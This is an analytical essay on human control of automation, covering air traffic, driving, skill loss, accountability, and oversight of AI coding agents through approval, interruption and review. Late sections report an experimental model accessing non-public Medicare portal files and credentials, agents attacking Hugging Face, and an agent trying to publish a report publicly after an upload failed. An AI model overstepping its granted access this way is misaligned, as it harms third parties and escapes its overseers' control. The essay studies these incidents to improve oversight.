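With the warning tool, the controller is in control of the conflicts they notice in time. They can scan the traffic and manage their workload without the tool.

With the automation that consults, the controller's answer depends on the timer. Suppose they need 12 seconds to understand a question and answer it, so they have to start within 8 seconds. They spend 40 per cent of their time on the radio, and a call that is under way lasts another 15 seconds on average (exponentially distributed). If questions arrive at random, the chance that a call will hold them up for too long is

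$$0.4 \times e^{-8/15} \approx 0.23.$$

The designer's default therefore settles almost one question in four. On a day when the controller is on the radio 70 per cent of the time, the default settles 41 per cent. Extending the timer from 20 to 40 seconds lowers these figures to 6 and 11 per cent. The questions let the controller decide about goals, which is a higher level than most decisions with the warning tool, but with a 20-second timer the default makes many of the decisions about goals instead.

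The automation that composes instructions sends the controller 90 an hour for approval. If the controller needs a minute to check each one against the traffic, checking an hour's instructions would take 90 minutes. Most approvals will have to be a formality. The controller can withhold any instruction, but must then find a better one for a sector with twice as many aircraft as they can handle. The controller is therefore embedded in the system, even though every instruction needs their approval.

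Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes the same difficulty. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster than a person and can take more into account, the person can't check in real time that each decision is correct, only judge whether it looks acceptable.

### When automation chooses what the operator attends to

When general monitoring is handed over, the automation chooses which problems the operator decides about. The operator has full authority over the conflicts the automation reports, but no perception point for anything else. General monitoring can still look like the safest task to hand over, because the operator keeps every decision about what to do.

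Suppose 100 problems develop over a month. The automation detects 90, and a controller who scans the traffic would detect 80. If they miss problems independently, they detect 98 between them. If the controller stops scanning, the total falls to 90, and the controller cannot act on the other 10. In practice, the two will probably miss some of the same problems because they rely on the same radar data.

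The automation's frame also limits what it can report. A tool that looks for flight plans that come too close together will not report that a pilot sounds confused on the radio. The controller may keep authority over framing (level 6) but rarely receives the information that would prompt a new frame.

The case for automated monitoring is still strong. In the example, the automation alone misses half as many problems as the controller alone. Bainbridge cites laboratory research showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automation doesn't tire, and the controller can spend the time it saves on planning.

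A good design would therefore let the operator influence which problems the automation selects. A controller could tell the automation to watch a particular aircraft or to report a wider range of problems. The display could also show problems the automation considered and dismissed. Lundberg and colleagues similarly argue that people who have been pushed out of a loop need to see how the automation decides and need new ways to affect it.

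### When automation monitors the operator

Automation that times its messages to suit the operator has to monitor the operator. In the Joint Control Framework, this makes the automation a subject and the operator its object process. The automation perceives where the operator is looking, decides that the operator is free, and acts by sending a question, with the goal of getting a timely answer. The Reduced Autonomy Workspace, which consulted the controller about flight SAS123, contains such a loop.

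An analyst would need to add a score for this pairing of controller and automation. The controller would appear on one score as the subject who directs the traffic, and on another as the process that the automation acts to influence. The controller can have both roles at once.

The loop has the usual problems of feedback control. The automation can't measure attention directly, so it may mistake a controller who is thinking hard for one who is idle. If questions arrive only when the controller's eyes stop moving, the controller may also learn to keep looking around to avoid them.

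This kind of monitoring can nevertheless give people more control. The vessel traffic officers who tried a digital assistant wanted it to take account of what they were doing, which requires observing them. A question held until the end of a radio call gives the controller more time to consider the answer. European Union rules require new cars to warn drivers who appear drowsy or distracted, which helps them keep control of the car.

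A control centre could use the same eye-movement measurements for other goals, such as delaying a message, handing a controller's aircraft to a colleague, or assessing the controller's performance at the end of the year. An analyst would judge whether the monitoring leaves the operator in control by asking who sets its goal, whether the operator can see and correct its estimate of their workload, and whether they can switch it off without losing the tool.

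Lundberg and colleagues describe a fuller reversal, in which a person who enjoys direct control steers while the automation oversees them. They don't think this is necessarily bad. An automated overseer at level 4 could report how well the person's actions meet the targets for noise or delay and leave the person free to organise the work.

### Evidence on operators outside the loop

Operators who only monitor may be unable to take over when the automation fails, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skill fades, and the same is true of the cognitive skill of working out what is wrong. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than in ordinary manual work.

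Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices using stored rules. When it failed, those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Awareness probably fell because participants shifted from actively working with information to passively receiving it, not because the display lacked information.

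An operator can be active without doing everything by hand. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people carried out a dynamic control task with the work divided between person and machine in various ways. Automating the physical execution of choices helped most while the system worked, but it made recovery harder when the system failed. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and was associated with better awareness, so awareness does not always fall as the machine does more.

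The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised found that higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance but worse awareness and recovery. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The benefit was stronger than the harm, with average rank correlations of about 0.5 for routine performance and about −0.3 each for awareness and recovery. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. By the tests, this is also where the operator starts to lose decision points.

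Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The crews followed procedures using a computer system with a manual version and three degrees of automation. Their awareness rose as automation increased. The researchers found neither the expected effect on workload nor a significant decline in how well crews handled a failure.

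Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and a system that helps crews manage faults would naturally keep helping. To measure awareness, crews were also asked how important various readings were, not what those readings currently showed, and an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

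Wickens and colleagues add that the crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. They also question whether eight crews in each condition were enough. If eight crews each tried two versions that truly differed by half a standard deviation, a standard test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. But they concede that their earlier meta-analysis lacked professional operators in complex settings.

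The two sides measured different things. Jamieson and Skraaning's result suggests that automation needn't make professionals worse at noticing faults in the plant. It provides little evidence about what happens when the automation gives wrong advice or stops, which is when an operator most needs to be in control.

Evidence from driving is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some studies find drivers look away from the road much more often when the car steers and controls its speed, while others suggest that workload stays close to that of manual driving.

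### Do operators lose their skills?

An operator can correct inattention by looking up, but can't recover a forgotten skill in the minutes available.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still scanned the instruments and handled the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation, and recognising a failed instrument. These results support Bainbridge's warning about cognitive skill more than her warning about manual skill.

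In a more recent medical study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on live colonoscopy video. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

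The examinations weren't randomized, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. The interval was also only a few months. The result fits Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing, since doctors who get used to waiting for a marker may search less actively without one. But it doesn't show whether they had lost a skill or just a habit of attention, which they might regain more quickly.

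Practicing without automation can preserve some skills, but it won't help if the work has become too fast or too dense for anyone to do by hand, as in the sector with 30 aircraft.

### Feeling in control

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing an event through one's own actions. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate it or to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People usually judge this interval to be shorter when they acted voluntarily.

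Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) used both methods with participants supervising a simulated aircraft. As automation increased, participants reported less control, and their time estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency. This could matter for safety if people who feel less like the cause of events also watch them less closely.

However, people can feel more in control when they have less control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked people to steer a dot to a target by pressing keys. In one condition, the computer ignored any press that would have taken the dot the wrong way. Participants felt more in control in that condition than when the computer responded to every press, evidently because the dot went where they wanted. Similarly, in George and colleagues' steering experiment, the drivers who reacted later to a failure reported feeling more in control.

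A helpful system can give people a sense of agency as long as its goal matches theirs. That feeling is weak evidence of what would happen if they wanted something else, which is what the tests are meant to establish.

### What autonomy means for people and machines

Some human-factors researchers object to calling any technology autonomous. A 2014 analysis argues that autonomy implies qualities machines can't have. An autonomous agent has a right to be wrong, because it is accountable for its choices and understands the values at stake. On this view, a drone that plans its own route is highly automated but not autonomous, and calling it autonomous encourages people to give up authority that belongs to them.

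Lundberg and colleagues use "autonomous" in the ordinary engineering sense, to describe a system that can manage itself to some degree. They define human autonomy more strongly, as the freedom to reason without constraints from authority and preconceptions. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also has a practical side, which is accountability. A machine can't answer for a decision, even if no person was in a position to make it.

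The four air traffic and drone specialists in Lundberg and colleagues' first workshop called the loss of human autonomy "The Computer in Brussels", after an imagined central system that issues instructions for controllers to follow. Lundberg and colleagues used the idea to ask what controllers would lose to such a system at each level of cognitive control.

The most lasting restrictions on operators come from the assumptions on which designers build the system. Suppose the designers assume that drones should fly freely except where an operator closes off airspace. An ambulance helicopter then approaches, and the operator thinks it should have a reserved tube through the traffic. If the software doesn't support reserved tubes, the operator can't create one, so a decision the designers made years earlier limits how the operator can respond.

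Freedom at one level can also reduce freedom at another. An operator who steers every drone will have no time to plan, so an operator who sets the plan has to leave the steering to others. Lundberg and colleagues therefore argue that automating the steering can increase human autonomy, as long as operators can work effectively on regulations and plans.

That condition is hard to meet because, in the researchers' own design, rules and regulations limit the operators at levels 4 to 6, so they work mainly at levels 2 and 3. Taking away level 1 doesn't automatically give them control at a higher level. The study is also a design exercise, with two small workshops, a simulation and no field trial, so it shows how the levels can constrain one another but not how controllers would fare in practice. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that one person's freedom to choose a level limits other people's,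 and they call the design of autonomous systems a question of power.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to define the kind of control people should keep. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a human might formally approve an attack without understanding or influencing it. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish it from effective control. They give a police officer with a well-trained dog as an example of control that is both effective and meaningful, whereas a drug dealer may control an attack dog very effectively but not meaningfully. The term therefore includes an ethical judgement, which the four tests leave out.

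Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, summarise two conditions from a philosophical account. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to humans' moral reasons, and *tracing* requires that people can trace how it reached a decision. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, the philosophers who proposed the conditions, word tracing more strictly. They require the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it, so a perfect computer log would not be enough.

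Neither condition requires the operator to steer. An automatic brake can respond to the reason not to run people over, and its designers may understand it well. Someone else can therefore have meaningful human control when the person at the controls is embedded in the system. Conversely, a controller who approves 90 instructions an hour may understand few of them, despite appearing in every log.

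Heikoop and Hagenzieker apply the idea to driving. They count 128 skills, 254 rules and 64 kinds of response to unfamiliar situations that a newly licensed European driver may need. Under conditional automation, the car performs nearly all the skills, leaving the driver with tasks such as checking the tyres and lights. Yet the driver must be ready to take over when alerted, as capably as if they had been driving all along. Heikoop and Hagenzieker call this expectation misplaced because unused skills deteriorate. They derived some of their counts by reasoning rather than observation, but the mismatch between what drivers practise and what they are expected to do doesn't depend on exact numbers.

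### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex system, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft.

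An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the automation had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the automation was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

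By the tests, she wasn't simply embedded in the system. She had a clear view of the road, a brake and the authority to use it, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. She is blameworthy for looking away, much as a drunk driver is for drinking. But Uber had designed a job of watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly, and the previous autumn it had removed the second person from each car. The investigators criticised Uber's oversight of drivers and its failure to guard against their growing complacency. Elish's point applies to the share of the blame that Uber bears for those earlier decisions.

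### The organisation around the operator

Those decisions don't appear in a model of one driver and one car. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) argues that standard models of human-automation interaction share this fault because they pair one person with one machine on a narrow task, whereas military operations and disaster response depend on several teams. In field studies of such work, people keep track of what their colleagues are doing, take on one another's roles and sometimes take the lead without a formal transfer.

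An operator's control therefore depends partly on colleagues. In the earlier telephone example, a controller who was too late to solve a conflict could have kept control of the sector with the help of a colleague who had been watching. An organisation that removes that colleague reduces the time margin, even if the software stays the same.

Something close to this happened on the night of 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers at the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide tolerated. Technicians had taken the main telephone system out of service, and part of the conflict-warning system was unavailable. A delayed flight to another airport took much of the controller's attention because he couldn't reach that airport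 by phone. Controllers in Germany saw the two aircraft converging and tried to call him, but couldn't get through. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told one crew to descend, just before their aircraft's own warning system instructed them to climb.

The controller had authority over both aircraft and could reach them by radio. As an individual operator at his display, he failed because he noticed the conflict too late, but as part of Skyguide he had lost the colleague, the warning and the telephone calls that could have helped him notice it earlier. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide, including managers who were not directing aircraft that night.

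## Delegating tasks to AI agents

The controller in Zurich might have separated the two aircraft if a warning had reached him sooner. People who delegate work to an AI agent also depend on what they find out and when, because the agent may take dozens of actions before they check on it.

An *AI agent* is an AI model with software tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that such a model takes part in a control loop once it can restart a service or change a job's settings, even though chatting with it looks like conversation. It then matters whether the model's authority fits the task and whether someone can see a consequential change in time.

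### One software task as a control loop

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice for delivery when they pay by gift card, and a developer tells a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent works on a copy of the shop's code. It finishes by opening a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before somebody *merges* them into the shared code.

| What happens | Subject | Point | Level of cognitive control |
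|---|---|---|---|
| Wants customers to stop paying twice, and instructs the agent | Developer | Decision, action | 5, goals |
| Reads the code that calculates charges | Agent | Perception | 1, physical |
| Treats the problem as a fault in the gift-card code | Agent | Decision | 6, frames |
| Plans to remove the second charge and add a test | Agent | Decision | 3, generic plans |
| Asks to run a command that edits one file | Agent | Action | 1, physical |
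| Reads the request and approves it | Developer | Perception, decision | 1, physical |
| Edits the file and runs the tests | Agent | Action, perception | 1, physical |
| Opens the pull request | Agent | Action | 1, physical |
| Reads the change and merges it | Reviewer | All three | 1 to 6, depending on care |

The developer controls two processes, the code and the agent, and affects the code mostly through the agent, much as an air traffic controller directs an aircraft through its pilot.

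In this example, the agent decided how to frame the problem. If the website actually submits each gift-card order twice, removing the second delivery charge hides the fault, and the warehouse keeps packing two parcels. The developer could approve every command without noticing, because each one is a sensible step in a plan that addresses the wrong problem.

### Approval, interruption and review

The developer could supervise this task in three ways, and many people combine them.

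| | Step-by-step approval | Interruption on demand | Review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Each action before it happens | Whatever the person watches as the agent works | The finished change and its test results |
| Decision | Whether this action goes ahead | Whether to stop or redirect the agent | Whether to accept the whole change |
| Action | Allow or refuse | Stop, correct or take over | Merge, reject or ask for changes |
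| If the person does nothing | The agent waits | The agent continues | The change waits |

Step-by-step approval gives the person the most decisions, but nearly all are at level 1 or 2. Some coding tools also let the agent present a plan before it starts, which gives the person a decision at level 3 or above.

A person can interrupt an agent to correct it at any level, including its understanding of the problem. But interruption works only while the person is watching, and silence counts as consent, as it does under a veto with a time limit.

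Given enough time to reconstruct the agent's plan and its framing of the problem, a reviewer at the end can judge both along with the code. But rejecting a pull request doesn't undo what the agent has done elsewhere, and the reviewer can't recall an apology the agent has already emailed to the affected customers.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, sorts agents by which of five roles they leave to the user. The table also draws on *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these roles and places them in the tradition of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

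| User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Directs every action |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point |
| Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when the agent, which leads, asks for them |
| Approver | Responds when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission |
| Observer | Reads the activity logs and can press an emergency off switch |

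One person can have several of these roles in a single task. The developer may be an approver for edits to the payment code and an observer of everything else. For the approver role, Feng and colleagues list preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem.

Choosing a role is only part of delegating a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as a series of decisions that allocate tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. It recommends clear roles, boundaries and intent, including when one agent delegates to another. For example, if the developer forbids the coding agent to contact customers and that agent hands the testing to a second agent, the prohibition must also apply to the second agent.

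Accountability is probably the hardest of these to transfer. A scientist runs an experiment carefully partly because a mistake could affect their own future. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, nothing comparable makes an AI agent careful beforehand, because people handle the response to its mistake among themselves. The developer can therefore give the agent authority over the payment code but will still have to answer for the result.

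### How often people approve and interrupt

Most of the figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the coding agent Claude Code. But the company also has records that outsiders lack.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's prompt and its next stop.

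Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise agents, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the rise in interruptions must follow from this change itself, since users who approve every command can stop the agent by refusing one and rarely need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The interruptions do show that many experienced users are still watching at least some of the time.

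Agents act too quickly to be watched closely with ease. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by early January. A later Anthropic study found that a prompt leads to about 10 actions on average. Together, these figures suggest roughly one action every few seconds, which is about as long as a person needs to read one.

The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About 35 per cent of its stops offered a choice between approaches, and 11 per cent asked for approval or confirmation. These stops resemble the questions in the Reduced Autonomy Workspace and have the same weakness, because the agent can ask only about doubts it detects. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

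For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, the same study estimates that 73 per cent of actions have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. A model classified each action on its own, without seeing the whole session or any later review, so the figures are weak evidence of how much attention the human was paying.

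The later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to attribute each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In the framework's terms, people mostly kept levels 3 to 5 and delegated the lower levels. These percentages count every decision equally, though one choice of file may matter more than several choices about the plan.

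A user's ability to direct the agent also depends on their knowledge. Each prompt from users who seemed expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices, and the experts' sessions ended in verified success at least twice as often. People who lose that expertise through disuse become less able to direct the agent.

### What approval catches

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 per cent of requests to run individual commands but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Users seem more likely to object to a plan than to a command, which supports the idea that whether the agent asks about a plan or a single command matters as much as whether it asks at all.

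Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if only three were bad, so the 97 per cent doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

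An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only 6 more, for a total of 943.

The testers had reason to be less careful than a developer at work. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The result therefore probably exaggerates how much people miss in their own projects. These conditions don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and that decline agrees with Bainbridge's point that people are poor at watching for rare events.

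Since 14 August, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default. It allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. Users now make fewer decisions, and software determines when they make most of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

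### Who reviews the finished code

Independent researchers have studied review at the end more than the other two arrangements, because open-source projects keep public records of it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects. About 61 per cent have no recorded review, and agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on the rest. The researchers note that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a record.

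*On Autopilot?* (2026) examines code that people wrote with AI. Of the merged pull requests, 79 per cent had received no review or comment from anyone but their contributor. Projects approved work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when it came from core members. The opposite was true of code that people wrote without AI.

A comparison across 224 organisations makes it doubtful that these figures reflect neglect of AI-written code in particular. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. A small number of prolific people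 whose work gets little review may therefore account for the gap.

People who run fleets of agents had much lower rates, under 30 per cent overall and about 40 per cent in repositories that stayed active throughout. But their rate was already about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they had such agents. Fan-out may not limit these operators much while their agents work, since an idle coding agent does no harm. The limit comes later, when somebody has to understand everything the agents produced.

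### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed evidence on review comes from one mid-sized software firm, studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

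Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use.

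The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from two alternative methods were only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also checked whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

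The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

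The percentages alone don't show that the total number of pull requests also grew. If the percentages and the total have the same baseline, then for every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review and 39 had a written human comment. Afterwards there were 310, of which about 99 had no human review and 65 had a written human comment. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

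He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that developers didn't merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Pull request authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. By these measures, quality didn't suddenly drop when human review decreased.

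That does not show that the human reviews were unnecessary. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. A steady merge rate means little if the standard for merging has become more lenient. Counting reversals and quick fixes also misses security holes, code that is hard to maintain, and faults that surface a year later. The data fit either of two explanations, that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch or that people hadn't been catching much.

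The records also can't show how carefully anyone reviewed a pull request, since an approval without comments may follow ten minutes of reading or none. A company could test this by planting known faults in some pull requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands.

The study shows that human review also dropped for code not written by AI. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. The amount of work seems to have grown beyond what reviewers had time for. This company gave its engineers AI tools without spending limits, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on review.

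### The Medicare portal

Review after the fact can also come much too late. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a company statement that the model was supposed to use published statistics. Instead, it opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal belonging to the agency Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records.

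The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
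| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 24 September | The Australian prime minister makes the incident public | 97 |

During the run, the agent held every perception, decision and action point that mattered. It was able to open the files but had no authority to. OpenAI could have stopped the agent only while it was working, but found the incident weeks later, after a separate attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face prompted a review of billions of earlier runs. The evidence had existed since June, but a record becomes a perception point only when someone or something examines it, as with the conflict on the air traffic controller's display.

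Unlike the earlier delay, the 29 days between OpenAI's documentation and its email passed after the company knew about the access. Services Australia, the only party that could repair the portal, still did not know. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, which added about a day and a half. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

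Its account also changed. The September email said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later public statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would at first have misjudged what it needed to secure.

The model was running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the case is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent does something similar. It does show how long an organisation can remain unaware of an agent's action even when it records what its agents do.

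### Where the comparison with vehicles and control rooms fails

Many agent tasks are easier to supervise than a moving vehicle because people can pause them. The developer can leave the gift-card fix half finished overnight, and the code will be the same in the morning. The time until an unwanted event is then practically unlimited, so waiting for approval only delays the work, whereas two converging aircraft keep getting closer while a controller decides. Developers can also restore an earlier version of the code, but a controller can't undo an aircraft's movement.

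Other actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or opening a file on somebody else's server, affect outside systems at once. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has four prompts and ten actions per prompt, so at that rate there would be an average of about one irreversible action every three sessions. This is a rough guide, because the 0.8 per cent comes from other companies' agents and irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work.

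An action can also become harder to undo over time. Suppose the developer merges a faulty fix on Friday and the shop overcharges 500 customers by Monday. Restoring the old code takes a minute, but the shop still has to refund those customers.

Agents are less predictable than vehicles over short periods as well. An airliner's momentum makes its position ten seconds from now nearly certain, while an agent's next action may have little to do with its last. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check stopped it. Someone watching the upload fail would have had no reason to expect the agent to try publishing the report, so their event horizon was effectively a single action.

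These differences suggest that whether an agent asks for approval should depend on what its action affects. An agent could edit and test code freely, leave the result for review, and wait for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible or outside the project. The user would then see one request every few sessions instead of dozens in one session, and might read it. This depends on knowing in advance which actions need approval, and that can be difficult. The Medicare task, for example, was supposed to involve only reading published statistics.
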